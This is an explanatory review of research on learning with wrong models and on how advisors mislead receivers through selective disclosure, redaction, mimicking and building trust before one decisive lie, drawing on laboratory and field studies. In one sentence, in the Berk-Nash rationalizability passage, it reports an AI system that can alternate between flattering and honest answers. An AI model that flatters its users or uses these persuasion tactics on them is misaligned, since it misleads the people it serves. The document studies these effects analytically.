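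In other cases, learning can settle on either a good or a bad outcome. One of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples is a worker who chooses no effort, some effort or high effort, with true success rates of about 8%, 50% and 90%. She thinks each step up in effort adds only 17 percentage points, and that the rest depends on her skill. If she makes no effort and fails, she concludes that she has no skill and that effort isn't worth it. If she makes a high effort, she usually succeeds and concludes that she is skilled. Each outcome has some chance of becoming permanent, whatever her prior over the skill levels she considers.

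### Small errors and equally good explanations

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) study whether beliefs, rather than actions, settle. Esponda and Pouzo use one of that paper's examples to show that a small error can have a large effect. In the example, a person wants to know whether her talent is low or high. Her chance of success is her talent times her effort, plus a base rate that she slightly underestimates. The more certain she is about her talent, the less effort she puts into testing it.

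Suppose her talent is really 0.2, the alternative is 0.6, and the base rate is 32%, though she thinks it is 30%. At an effort of 0.5, she succeeds 42% of the time. She would expect 40% if her talent were low and 60% if it were high, so the evidence favors low talent, which is correct. As she becomes surer of this, her effort falls. At an effort of 0.04, she succeeds 32.8% of the time, but she would expect 30.8% with low talent and 32.4% with high talent. The evidence now favors high talent, so she moves away from the correct belief just before settling on it. A smaller error in the base rate would have the same effect at a lower effort. With more than two levels of talent, she eventually becomes certain of the highest, whatever the truth.

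Comparing fits at the equilibrium itself would not reveal this, because with no effort both hypotheses fit equally well. Frick and colleagues instead compare them at all nearby beliefs. They say that hypothesis θ dominates θ′ at action a if, for some q > 0,

Σ Q(y|a) · [Qθ′(y|a) / Qθ(y|a)]^q ≤ 1, summed over the possible results y

As before, Q gives the true probabilities and Qθ those that hypothesis θ predicts. When θ dominates θ′, the learner's odds for θ′ against θ, raised to the power q, never rise on average. This makes the quantity a supermartingale, and it must converge because it can't go below zero. If θ strictly dominates every alternative, with the same q, at the actions she takes when nearly certain of θ, she is likely to become certain of θ once she gets close. If some alternative strictly dominates θ at those actions, she is sure to move away.

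Sometimes several hypotheses fit equally well no matter how much data arrives, and learning may then settle on the simpler one. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) gives the example of a worker whose career has stalled. She could have no ability, in which case her circumstances don't matter, or she could have some ability that her circumstances exactly cancel out. Both explanations match her results perfectly, but the second needs two quantities to take exact values and the first needs only one. After n observations, the values that still fit form a narrow strip around the first explanation and a small spot around the second. The strip's width shrinks like 1/√n and the spot's area like 1/n, so the odds of the first explanation over the second grow in proportion to √n. She ends up blaming herself, even though she has no built-in preference for simple explanations.

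*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) gives a method for narrowing down what a learner will do in the long run, even if her actions never settle. The method starts with all her actions and keeps only those that are optimal under some belief that best fits data the remaining actions could produce. It repeats this step until no more actions drop out. Every action she takes infinitely often survives, so if only one survives, she converges to it. Both of the seller's two prices survive, so the method can't show how rarely she charges 10. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) has a similar case, in which an AI system choosing between flattering and honest answers can alternate between them.

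No single method covers every problem. Esponda and Pouzo note in their 2026 survey that the results on actions apply only to finite sets of actions and don't describe cycles. The equations for frequencies become hard to solve when there are many actions, and many applications of the results on beliefs are limited to a finite number of hypotheses.

### Waiting for a mistake or starting one

An advisor who profits from the manager's mistrust of her team, perhaps by selling her monitoring software, can wait for it to develop. Her overconfidence leads her to the same mistrustful belief from any starting point, and controlling the team more closely strengthens that belief. The advisor's main risk is that she becomes so pessimistic that she gives up the job.

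Early evidence matters much more in the example of the seller and her rivals. If she starts from even odds and tosses a coin whenever her two options look equally good, she has a 50% chance of ending up with the wrong output. Suppose an advisor wants her to produce less, so he begins by showing her three rivals who produced two units, and she takes them to be typical. Her odds rise to 8 to 1, and her chance of making the mistake permanently rises to about 94%. He needs to influence only the first few cases, because her own choices produce the later evidence.

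An advisor who earns a commission when the other seller charges 10 gets it in only one period out of 36, however long he waits. To earn it more often, he would have to change what she sees. The convergence results don't cover that case, because they assume the process generating the data stays the same while she learns. Esponda and Pouzo point out that a player who knew how others learn could try to manipulate them, and that play might then settle somewhere other than a Nash equilibrium.

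## Do people keep wrong models in the face of feedback?

The theory describes what someone with a wrong model would come to believe if she paid attention to everything she saw and followed Bayes' rule. Economists have only begun to test it on people, and a 2026 review, *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, calls the empirical literature in economics "still nascent". In the best of these studies, people keep mistakes through long runs of good feedback, with no advisor trying to mislead them, mainly because they trust their first answer and don't study the results. Many improve once something makes them look at the results.

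### Knowing the facts and learning less

Suppose 15 projects out of 100 are successes, and a test of any project gives the right result 80% of the time. The test comes out positive for 12 of the 15 successes and 17 of the 85 failures, so a project that tests positive has a 12 in 29, or 41%, chance of being a success. Many people put the chance at 80%, an error known as base-rate neglect because it ignores how rare successes are.

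Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave this problem to 128 students in California. Half knew the two figures, 15 in 100 and 80%, and half did not. All the students then went through 200 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a new project and showed its test result and whether it succeeded. The full record stayed on the screen. The students' answers did not affect what they saw, so they could not miss the evidence they needed, as the manager did by never trying her own staff.

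The informed students could have worked out the right answer before the first round, but only 5% did, and 56% ignored the base rate completely. Their average answer for a positive test fell from 64% to 54% over the 200 rounds. The uninformed students, who had to guess at first, went from 60% to 46% and ended closer to the right answer than the informed students did.

The whole difference came from the informed students who had begun by ignoring the base rate. Those who began with another answer did about as well as the uninformed. By the last round, about a third of the informed students were close to the answer that ignores the base rate, and another third were close to the frequencies they had seen.

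Three variations on the experiment help to explain why. In one, the computer told informed students after the first round that their answer was wrong, without saying what the right answer was or even whether theirs was too high. In another, a running table showed how often projects with each test result had succeeded. The average answers for a positive test after 200 rounds were:

| Feedback | Informed | Uninformed |
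|---|---|---|
| Round-by-round record | 54% | 46% |
| Record, plus a message that the first answer was wrong | 43% | not tried |
| Running table of frequencies | 44% | 41% |

The message worked even on students who had started by ignoring the base rate, so they could learn from the record and had only needed a reason to doubt themselves.

The third variation measured attention. Students could lock in their answer at any point and stop seeing feedback, but this didn't let them leave early. Half of the informed students stopped within 20 rounds, and only 4% watched all 200. Among the uninformed, 94% watched more than 20 rounds and 31% watched all 200. Twenty rounds contain about six positive tests. At the true rate of 41%, at least four of the six will be successes about one time in five, which wouldn't surprise someone who believes the rate is 80%.

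To separate confidence from attention, Esponda and colleagues fitted a simple formula:

belief = (η × first answer + σn × observed frequency) / (η + σn)

Here n is the number of relevant observations, σ is the share of them that the student takes in, and η is the number of observations that her first answer counts for. For positive tests, the estimates are η = 4.2 and σ = 10% for informed students, and η = 2.2 and σ = 18% for uninformed ones. A typical student saw 59 positive tests, so an informed student who starts at 64% should end at about 51%. If she took in 18% of the tests, as uninformed students do, she would end at about 48%. If her first answer also counted for only 2.2 observations, she would end at about 45%. Confidence in the first answer and inattention therefore matter about equally. This split depends on the assumption that students who had the running table took in all of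 it.

The formula also implies that these students would eventually reach the truth, because the weight on the first answer shrinks as observations accumulate. An informed student would need nearly 1,000 rounds to get within three points of it. But the average was 53% after 100 rounds and 54% after 200, whereas the formula predicts a further fall of about four points over that period. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining error was permanent or only very slow to fade. Either way, most of these students could accept the right answer when they saw it in a table, so their error is of a different kind from the taxpayer's belief in a flat rate, which no number of tax bills would correct.

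Summaries brought nearly all the students in Esponda and colleagues' experiment close to the right answers, but fewer understood the problem. The students then got a new problem, with 95 successes in 100 and a test that is right 85% of the time, so the chance of success after a negative test is 77%. Students who had known the facts in the original problem answered 41% on average, and a quarter of them ignored the base rate again. Among those who had learned from feedback alone, 47% ignored it.

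A second experiment, on voting, also tested the role of confidence, with 130 online participants in each version and 99 rounds. The participant and a computer each voted for either a sure $6 or a gamble that paid $10 or nothing. The gamble went ahead only if both voted for it, and the computer voted for it only when it would pay $10. A vote for the gamble therefore always earned $6 or $10, but it looked risky, and many people voted for the sure payment. Between rounds, participants saw what someone else had earned from one vote or the other. By the last round, 57% of those who knew the rules and payoffs voted for the gamble, compared with 75% of those who had to discover them.

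Esponda and colleagues then described the same options in a more complicated way, so the choice no longer looked like one between safety and risk. Informed participants were less sure of their first answers, and 70% of them eventually voted for the gamble. This fits the idea that confidence blocks learning, although the new description may also have changed what people thought the problem was about.

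### Eighteen years without noticing

Farmers on the Indonesian island of Nusa Penida grow seaweed by tying cuttings, called pods, to lines in the water. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) surveyed 489 of these farmers, who had 18 years of experience on average and harvested several times a year. Nearly all could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and about as many would not guess at the best size.

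The researchers then ran trials with 117 of the farmers on their own plots, using about 300 pods per farmer. For 65 of them, they took pods that the farmer had cut as usual and sorted them into small, medium and large. The average farmer's pods varied by 39 grams, about a third of the weight of a typical pod, so earlier harvests already contained evidence about size. Hanna and colleagues estimate that the median farmer in this group could have earned 7% more by always using the best of the three sizes.

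For the other 52 farmers, the researchers planted a wider range of sizes, and the estimated gain was 38%. So inattention was probably only part of the problem. Some farmers may never have tried the sizes that would have suited them best, and paying closer attention to their own harvests would not have revealed those sizes. Both figures are projections from trial yields at past prices, since nobody measured the farmers' later incomes.

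The farmers helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, and could see all the data. At the next survey, their pod sizes had not changed significantly compared with those of farmers outside the trials. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of the results from his own plot and talked him through it, pointing out which size had done best. About two months later, the participants' pods were about 7 grams heavier relative to the comparison group's. The average pod had weighed 106 grams at the start.

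The 7-gram effect is significant only at the 10% level, and not even then when the analysis controls for fixed differences between farmers. The evidence is stronger that the effect of the trial alone differs from the effect after the summary (p = 0.003, or 0.015 with that control). The average may also hide part of the response, because about 30% of the farmers in the sorting trial learned that their smallest pods did best.

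The main alternative explanation is that the farmers followed the recommendation that came with the summary, though only about 10% had said beforehand that they would change their methods because the government or a charity recommended it, while about 40% said they would respond to results from other plots. Hanna and colleagues also consider whether careful cutting was not worth the effort, but the farmers' reaction to the summary counts against this. Another possibility they consider is that the farmers couldn't do the arithmetic, but the farmers' good choice of spacing counts against that. However, the farmers knew during the trial that a summary was coming, which gave them less reason to study the raw figures.

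### Models that people build from data

People can also get a wrong model from accurate but incomplete data. In *Sticky Models*, Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025) asked 784 online participants to predict which projects would succeed, using a table of 40 past cases. Each project had a color and a playing-card suit. Projects with one suit succeeded 80% of the time and those with the other 20%, whatever their color. But one color appeared more often with the better suit, so anyone who looked only at color would see a success rate of 65% for that color and 35% for the other.

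Half of the participants studied color first and half studied suit first, and then everyone saw the complete table. Of those who started with color, 79% still thought color mattered, compared with 69% of those who started with suit. Their average estimates of its effect were 7.3 and 4.7 percentage points, respectively, when the correct answer was zero. The model people learned first affected their later beliefs, but it explains only a small part of the error, because most of those who started with suit made the same mistake.

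The trace appeared only in participants who spent little time on the complete table relative to the first one. This suggests inattention, but participants chose how long to spend, so those who spent less may have differed in other ways. The effect on their choices between projects was weak. The experiment also did not include later rounds of feedback, which might have removed the error.

Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025), in *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, looked for the mistakes people make when they start with no model. They showed 230 students 27 recorded observations of each of 11 imaginary machines, which had two lights and a sound. The students took notes and later used them to predict the sound from the lights at least 27 times for each machine, without feedback. They were right 71% of the time. The best possible score was 81%, and always predicting a sound would have scored about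 62%. Where both errors were possible, students ignored a relevant light 24% of the time and relied on an irrelevant one 20% of the time. Individual students tended to make the same type of error across machines.

Some of these errors may come from poor notes, since only about half of the students summarized the patterns they would need. Students who ignored a useful light often predicted erratically, missing even that the sound was more common than silence. They seem to have had no model, a possibility that the theory of misspecified learning leaves out. Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, also found that people often fail to form a model, and that when several models fit, people are drawn to the same simple ones. People who have models to choose from can be too sure of one. Musolff and Zimmermann (2025), in *Model Uncertainty*, report that people who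 face two complex models of a company's value neglect their uncertainty about which is correct.

### What reduces the error

People correct themselves much faster when a wrong idea fails immediately and visibly. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), people thought aloud while working out the rules of unfamiliar computer games. Across 144 attempts, the researchers recorded 15 false conclusions that players had accepted, and saw players correct 11 of them by playing on. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) describes 100 children who had learned to open boxes with keys of the same color, a rule that then failed. At first, 79 of them tried the rule, and they most often gave it up after one or two attempts. Even so, 30 of the 100 mostly chose by color again in four later trials. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) found that many adults also reject a model when the correlations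 it predicts contradict the data. A single round in the project experiment could never contradict a wrong model so clearly, because an 80% chance of success still allows for failures.

Experience helped much less. The farmers had 18 years of it, and their response to the trials did not vary detectably with experience or education, although the sample may have been too small to show a difference. Experience with something similar can even mislead people. Hanna and colleagues cite farmers in northern India who replaced their bullocks with tractors. These farmers neglected the oil filters but put blankets over the hoods in cold weather, perhaps because their bullocks had needed to be kept warm.

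None of these experiments varied the stakes, so they don't directly test whether more money would help. The seaweed farmers already had a good part of their income at stake. Larger losses would not necessarily have drawn their attention to pod size, because a farmer who thinks size hardly matters doesn't know he is losing anything by ignoring it.

The evidence is strongest for better summaries, and most of it comes from the laboratory. The running table closed about three quarters of the gap between the informed students' average answer and the truth. An explanation can help too. In a breast cancer screening version of the base-rate problem, described in the 2026 review, people made the error less often when they learned that harmless cysts cause the false alarms. But whoever prepares a summary has to know which relationship to show. The seaweed researchers broke the yields down by pod size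 because they already suspected it mattered. A table of yields by line spacing from the same harvests would not have corrected the farmers' mistake.

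## Can an advisor prevent learning when the receiver's model is right?

An advisor who summarizes evidence may prefer that the receiver learn nothing from the summary. A receiver whose model is right provides a baseline for seeing how much the advisor gains when her model is wrong. She knows how the evidence arises and how the advisor decides what to report.

A receiver with a correct model can fail to learn even without an advisor. The advertiser who varied her spending too little was an example. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* proves that planning ahead doesn't solve her problem if she discounts the future at all. In the cases below, the receiver's choices don't affect the evidence, so any failure to learn is caused by the advisor.

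### One true signal out of two

Bird and Frug (2026), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, study an advisor who cannot lie. Suppose the advisor manages a company that is either good or bad, and the receiver is an analyst at a rating agency. Each period the advisor privately sees two independent signals about the company, each favorable or unfavorable, and must disclose exactly one.

Let θG be the probability that a signal is favorable if the company is good, and θB the lower probability if it is bad. The manager has a choice only when his two signals differ. If he always discloses the unfavorable one in that case, he discloses a favorable signal with probability θ², the chance that both are favorable, where θ is θG or θB depending on the company. If he always discloses the favorable one, the probability is 1 − (1 − θ)², or 2θ − θ². By randomizing when the signals differ, he can produce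 any probability in between.

To keep the analyst from learning, he must produce favorable reports at the same rate whether the company is good or bad. That is possible only if the lowest rate for a good company is no higher than the highest rate for a bad one:

θG² ≤ 2θB − θB²

Bird and Frug call this condition "Keeping in the Dark". Whether it holds depends on how accurate the signals are:

| Signals are right | Favorable reports, good company | Favorable reports, bad company |
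|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 64% to 96% | 4% to 36% |
| 60% of the time | 36% to 84% | 16% to 64% |

With 80% accuracy, the ranges don't overlap, so the analyst eventually learns the truth. With 60% accuracy, the ranges overlap and the manager can stop her from learning it. When signals are equally accurate in both states, the cutoff between these two cases is an accuracy of 1/√2, or about 71%.

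For example, he can make half of his reports favorable whether the company is good or bad. With 60% accuracy, the two signals differ 48% of the time. If the company is good, both are favorable 36% of the time, so he discloses the favorable one in 7 out of 24 mixed cases. If it is bad, both are favorable 16% of the time, so he discloses the favorable one in 17 out of 24 mixed cases. Every report is true, but the analyst learns nothing, even though she knows his strategy. He has no reason to deviate, because she ignores his reports.

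The manager can do better by choosing when to stop the analyst from learning. Suppose she starts with a 30% belief that the company is good and approves it in any period when her belief is at least 50%, the same figures as for the judge and the prosecutor. The manager discloses favorable signals whenever he can until her belief reaches 50%, and then makes his reports uninformative. Her belief always reaches 50% eventually if the company is good, but if it is bad, she may find that out first. The last favorable report takes her belief to between 50% and 57%, and since her final beliefs must average 30%, she eventually approves between 53% and 60% of companies.

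The prosecutor's limit was also 60%. Bird and Frug show that the manager can get as close to it as he likes with a more elaborate strategy that includes uninformative stretches before approval. Unlike the prosecutor, he needs no commitment. But if the analyst starts just below her threshold, between 43% and 50% in this example, no equilibrium comes close to the corresponding limit.

### An advisor who starts out ignorant

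Bird and Frug also consider a bureaucrat who starts out knowing no more than the politician he reports to, whereas the manager knew whether his company was good. The politician wants to enact one of two reforms, depending on the state, and the bureaucrat wants to prevent both. Like the manager, he sees two signals each period and discloses one.

The advisor cannot hide everything from the receiver at first. When his signals differ, he doesn't know which one points to the truth, so he can't bias his reports against the truth. But he learns more than the receiver does, because each period he sees a signal that she doesn't.

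When signals were 60% accurate, the manager disclosed the misleading one in 17 out of 24 mixed cases, or 70.8%. The bureaucrat can match this if he guesses the state correctly at least that often and discloses the signal that contradicts his guess. Suppose he begins by choosing at random which signal to disclose. After five periods, the majority of his hidden signals is right 68% of the time, which is not enough. After seven periods it is right 71% of the time, and from then on he can stop her from learning anything more.

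By then the politician has seen seven signals. Even if all seven agree, her odds are only 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1, a confidence of 94.5%. If she requires 95%, she never enacts a reform, although she receives true evidence forever. She would reach a threshold of 90% only if the first six signals agreed, which happens about 5% of the time. Bird and Frug report that a more complicated strategy can prevent reform with certainty even if she acts once her confidence exceeds 92.5%.

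### A law of large numbers for filtered evidence

The same reasoning applies to other ways of filtering data, such as removing outliers or occasionally fabricating a result. In each state, the advisor can produce only certain distributions of reports under the rules that bind him. By Bird and Frug's manipulation-proof law of large numbers, if no two states share such a distribution, the receiver learns the true state in the long run, whatever the advisor does.

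The advisor can't prevent learning, even if he knows the state and changes his strategy every period. Over time, the distribution of reports approaches an average of distributions that are possible in the true state. Any such average is also possible in that state, and a gap separates it from every distribution possible in the other states. With 80% accuracy, the analyst can learn the state without knowing the manager's strategy, by waiting to see whether the share of favorable reports settles above 64% or below 36%.

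If the states have more than one distribution in common, the advisor can produce almost any pattern of long-run beliefs, restricted only by Bayes-plausibility, as the prosecutor was. He uses the frequency of favorable reports as a code. For example, with 60% accuracy, a manager could make half of his reports favorable whenever the company is good. If the company is bad, he makes half of them favorable with probability 3/7 and 40% of them favorable otherwise. An analyst who starts with a 30% belief that the company is good ends at 50% if half of the reports are favorable and at zero if 40% are, just as the judge did.

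This result shows what is feasible, but the manager might not want to follow through. If his company is bad and the plan calls for 40%, he would rather switch to 50%, so this particular scheme works only if he can commit to it.

The advisor can sometimes prevent a decision even when the states that matter most are easy to tell apart. Suppose signals are favorable 20%, 50% or 80% of the time when the state is low, medium or high, respectively. He can't make the low state look high, but he can make the medium state look like either. If medium has a prior of 80% and the others 10% each, he can flip a coin in the medium state to decide whether to imitate low or high. The receiver can then rule out one of the extreme states, but her belief in medium stays at 80%.

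Another of Bird and Frug's examples shows why the receiver should look at more than averages. Each period the advisor draws three numbers from −2, 0 and 2, drops one, and reports the average of the other two. In the positive state, 2 comes up about 47% of the time and −2 about 19%, and in the negative state the figures are reversed. If he always drops the highest number in the positive state and the lowest in the negative one, his reports average zero in both, so a receiver who tracks only the average never learns the state. A receiver who tracks the whole distribution does learn it, because about 25% of the reports are −1 in the positive state, compared with 22.5% in the negative one.

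### When the advisor's motives are unknown

In *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023), the advisor can report anything he likes, and the receiver doesn't know what the advisor wants. One application is a doctor who may be sincere or paid by a drug company. Suppose the doctor keeps getting new evidence on whether a drug works, with each piece right 75% of the time, and gives his patient a report after each piece. A sincere doctor reports what he sees, so 75% of his reports are positive if the drug works and 25% if it doesn't. A paid doctor makes up his reports so that 75% are positive whether or not the drug works.

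If only 25% of the reports are positive, the patient knows that the doctor is sincere and the drug is useless. If 75% are positive, either the drug works or the doctor is paid and it doesn't. Let ω be her prior probability that the drug works and λ her prior probability that the doctor is sincere. Her belief that it works is then

ω / [ω + (1 − ω)(1 − λ)]

If she started at 50% on both questions, she ends at two thirds. Further reports don't change her belief, even though her model includes the truth, because a sincere doctor with a good drug and a paid doctor with a useless one produce the same reports.

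Cheng and Hsiaw call this strategy mimicking. An advisor who wants the receiver to be wrong can instead reverse every signal, which they call mirroring. Suppose two investors each start with a 50% belief that a stock is good, and an advisor sends an endless series of reports, 75% of them positive. The investor who is 80% sure the advisor is honest raises her belief to 80%, while the one who is only 20% sure lowers hers to 20%, so they end up disagreeing after seeing the same reports.

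These equilibria exist only if the receiver is unsure whether the advisor shares her interests. If she knows that he does, she can learn the truth, and if she knows that he doesn't, she ignores him, so he can't mislead her.

Letting the receiver pay to check the facts does not remove the problem. The patient at two thirds would pay at most a third of her loss from a wrong decision, and a patient who trusted the doctor more would pay less. Concern about reputation can make an advisor more honest, but Cheng and Hsiaw show that it can also mean nobody learns anything from his reports in any equilibrium.

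### The limit that a correct model imposes

The advisors in these cases face a common limit, which follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the receiver's prior belief in state G, and let f(s|G) and f(s|B) be the probabilities of report s in states G and B. She expects report s with probability

m(s) = p · f(s|G) + (1 − p) · f(s|B)

After report s, her belief in G is p · f(s|G) / m(s). If her likelihoods are right, the average of her later beliefs is

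Σ m(s) · [p · f(s|G) / m(s)] = p · Σ f(s|G) = p

The m(s) terms cancel, and the probabilities f(s|G) add up to one. The same calculation applies to every later report, so her average belief stays at the prior. Since no belief can be below zero, the chance that her belief ends up at ν or higher cannot exceed p/ν. With a prior of 30% and a threshold of 50%, this gives the 60% limit.

That average covers all states, weighted by the prior. In a given state her average belief usually does move, as *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) notes. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, show that if her model is correct, her average belief in the true state is never lower than her prior. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove that the chance her belief in the truth ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior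 is at most δ. If she starts at 50%, an advisor has at most a 10% chance of ever pushing her below 5%.

These guarantees apply to her belief in the complete truth, including the truth about the advisor. A patient with a paid doctor and a useless drug always ends up two thirds sure that the drug works, although she started at 50%. Her belief that the doctor is paid and the drug is useless still rises, from 25% to 33%. Hart and Rinott warn that their result can fail for a broader claim, such as "the drug is useless", that is true in more than one state.

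### Why the limit fails when the likelihoods are wrong

The m(s) terms cancel only if reports arrive as often as the receiver expects. If report s really arrives with probability q(s), her average later belief is

Σ q(s) · p · f(s|G) / m(s)

and nothing keeps this equal to p.

Suppose signals are 60% accurate and the analyst starts with a 50% belief that the company is good. She thinks the manager picks which signal to disclose at random, but he discloses a favorable one whenever he can. She expects his first report to be favorable half the time, but it is favorable 84% of the time if the company is good and 64% if it is bad, or 74% on average. A favorable report raises her belief to 60% and an unfavorable one lowers it to 40%, so after one report her average belief is 0.74 × 60% + 0.26 × 40% = 54.8%.

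The error grows with every report, as it did for the reader who misjudged the slant of her news source. After 100 reports from a bad company, 64 of them favorable, the receiver puts the odds that the company is good at about 85,000 to 1. Bengio and colleagues' bound doesn't protect her, because she gives the manager's real strategy a prior probability of zero. She becomes certain that the company is good whether it is or not, so her average belief rises from 50% to 100%.

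More accurate signals would protect her in this case. With 80% accuracy, at most 36% of a bad company's reports can be favorable, so she would still recognize it as bad.

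## How does an advisor exploit a receiver whose model is wrong?

Suppose the owner of a company asks a consultant about every contract that suppliers offer her, and later finds out whether his advice was right. Of these contracts, 90% are routine and 10% are large. The consultant is always right about the routine ones and always wrong about the large ones, because the suppliers pay him to mislead her about those. The owner can tell the two kinds apart but assumes that he is equally reliable about both, so his 90% overall accuracy may be enough to make her trust his advice on the large ones.

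Her subjective model includes every reliability θ between 0 and 1, as long as it applies to all contracts. The misfit of θ is

0.9 × ln(1/θ) + 0.1 × ln[1/(1 − θ)]

The first term comes from the routine contracts and the second from the large ones. The misfit is 0.362 at a reliability of 80%, 0.325 at 90% and 0.346 at 95%. It is smallest at exactly 90%, the share of all his advice that was right, so she comes to believe that he is 90% reliable.

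Suppose that right advice on a routine contract earns the receiver $100 and wrong advice costs her $400, and that both amounts are 100 times larger for a large contract. For both types, following the advisor is profitable on average if he is right more than 80% of the time. She believes he is right 90% of the time on each type, so she always follows him, expecting to gain an average of $50 from a routine contract and $5,000 from a large one. In fact, he is right on every routine contract and wrong on every large one, so she gains $100 from each routine contract and loses $40,000 on each large one.

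Checking more contracts in the same mix does not change her belief. The standard error of her estimate falls from three percentage points after 100 contracts to 0.3 after 10,000, but the estimate still centers on 90%. She is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Checking a different mix would change her belief but not correct it. If half of the contracts she checked were large, she would put his reliability at 50% and ignore him even about routine contracts, where he is always right. If her model allowed separate reliabilities for large and routine contracts, ten large contracts would be enough for her to see the pattern.

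Her threshold lets the consultant be wrong about almost a fifth of the contracts she checks, and he gives the wrong advice where it benefits him most. If 30% of the contracts were large, he would have to give honest advice on about a third of the large ones.

Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, sets out a general theory of people who learn like this. They sort situations into groups, called analogy classes, and learn how others behave on average in each group. They then expect that average behavior in every situation in the group. In equilibrium, the average has to be correct:

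expected behavior = Σ (share of the group's cases that are of kind k) × (actual behavior in kind k), summed over the kinds k

For the owner, this gives 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. Common situations get most of the weight, so people extrapolate from them to rare ones. Jehiel gives three reasons people might group situations: they may receive only summary statistics, notice some features more than others, or find it easier to learn from pooled data.

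### Building trust for one decisive lie

An advisor's honesty can also depend on what has happened so far. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) studies receivers who have correct but coarse knowledge of how others behave. Such a receiver may know how often each type of advisor lies on average, but not when. The theory formalizes the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character and neglect the situation.

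An earlier version, *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005), uses the example of eye contact. Suppose half of all people are manipulative. They dislike looking others in the eye and do it only when they want something, which is in 10% of their encounters. Everyone else always makes eye contact. If someone looks a receiver in the eye and she relies on these averages, she puts the chance that the person is not manipulative at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%. But in the encounters where her trust matters, everyone looks her in the eye, so the correct probability is still 50%.

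The two economists later designed a longer game for the laboratory. In each of 20 rounds, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The advisor sees it and sends a message, the receiver picks a number between 0 and 1, and then she learns the state. She loses the squared distance between her number and the state, and a manipulative advisor gains the same amount. The fifth round counts five times as much as any other. One advisor in five is a machine that always tells the truth. The others are manipulative, and the receiver knows they lie half the time on average.

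A coarse receiver assumes that a manipulative advisor is equally likely to lie or tell the truth in every round. Each true message therefore doubles her odds that she is facing a machine, which rise from 1:4 at the start to 4:1 after four true messages. In round five she sees a 20% chance that the advisor is manipulative and a 50% chance that a manipulative advisor lies, so she puts the chance of a lie at 10%. Her best choice differs from the message by exactly that chance, so she chooses a number only 0.1 away from it.

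The advisor does best by telling the truth four times and then lying. He earns 0.36 points from the honest rounds and 5 × 0.9² = 4.05 from the lie, for a total of 4.41. If he lied in round one, the receiver would know he was manipulative and choose 0.5 from then on, so he would earn only 2.36 over the same five rounds. After the lie in round five, she ignores him, so he can lie in nine of the remaining 15 rounds without losing points. That makes ten lies in 20 rounds, so her belief about his average is correct.

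A receiver who understood the advisor's strategy would be most suspicious in round five, after four true messages. In the standard equilibrium, where receivers do understand it, manipulative advisors use this tactic only about 14% of the time.

Ettinger and Jehiel show that a coarse player can lose more than a rational one would have to. In one two-round zero-sum game, a rational second player can hold her average loss to about 7.8 points, but a coarse one loses 10. A clever opponent gives up half a point in the first round by copying a simpler type of player who always makes the same move. The coarse player then thinks he is twice as likely to be the simpler type as not and prepares for that move again, so he makes a different one and wins 7 points.

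### Testing the tactic on students

A total of 417 people, mostly students in Paris, played the 20-round game or a variant of it between 2007 and 2019. Participants in the main version played five times, with partners drawn at random each time. Receivers knew how often human advisors lied on average but not what those advisors gained from lying.

Human advisors used the tactic in 28% of games, twice as often as the standard equilibrium predicts. It earned them 3.61 points over the first five rounds, compared with 2.92 for advisors who lied earlier. After four true messages, advisors lied in round five about half the time, but receivers acted on average as if the chance was about 29%. Of these receivers, 57% trusted the advisor more and more through round five, and 24% became more cautious in that round.

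These results fit a population in which three quarters of the players are coarse and one quarter are rational. The researchers chose that split to match the 28%, so matching that figure is not evidence for the theory. But the same split also fits the receivers' behavior and the sessions with fewer machines.

The result was weaker in other variants. When receivers knew what the advisors stood to gain, advisors used the tactic 19% of the time, and after the second game it no longer earned them significantly more than lying earlier did. When the game ended after round five, advisors used the tactic only 5% of the time, which neither theory predicts.

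Receivers also learned from being fooled. In the last two games of the main version, 30% of receivers whom an advisor had already deceived this way became cautious in round five, compared with 3% of the others. The tactic should therefore work best where new receivers keep replacing experienced ones.

### Hiding part of a true message

In *Persuasion with endogenous misspecified beliefs* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, 2021), the advisor can redact his message so that the receiver learns only that it is one of several. She knows which messages he writes in each state but not how he chooses what to hide, and she interprets a redacted message as if that choice carried no information.

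Take the rating analyst who starts with a 30% belief that a company is good and approves it at 50%. Suppose the manager now writes one of four messages: "sound", "weak sales", "high costs" or "too much debt". He writes "sound" if the company is good and picks one of the other three at random if it is bad. He then hides enough of the message that the analyst can tell only that it says either "sound" or, for example, "weak sales". Good companies always send one of those two messages, and bad companies do so a third of the time, so her belief that the company is good rises to

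0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/3) ≈ 56%

If the manager also redacts "sound" this way, pairing it at random with one of the three criticisms, the analyst approves every company, although only 30% are good. The prosecutor, by comparison, could get at most 60% of defendants convicted. An analyst who knew the manager's redaction rule would see that good and bad companies produce the same redacted messages, so she would still believe that each company had a 30% chance of being good.

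Eliaz and colleagues characterize the highest probability of persuasion such an advisor can achieve. The calculation is short if he can pool any messages he likes and the receiver approves a company when she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. Let p be her prior that a company is good and n the number of possible messages. He does best to reserve one message for good companies and spread the bad companies over the other n − 1. A bad company's message gets approval only if bad companies send it at most p/(1 − p) of the time. He can therefore win approval every time if 1/(n − 1) ≤ p/(1 − p), that is, if p ≥ 1/n. If p is lower and there are at least three messages, he has to use one message for companies she will reject, and the highest probability of approval is (n − 1) × p. With four messages and a prior of 20%, that is 60%, compared with 40% if the receiver knows his whole strategy.

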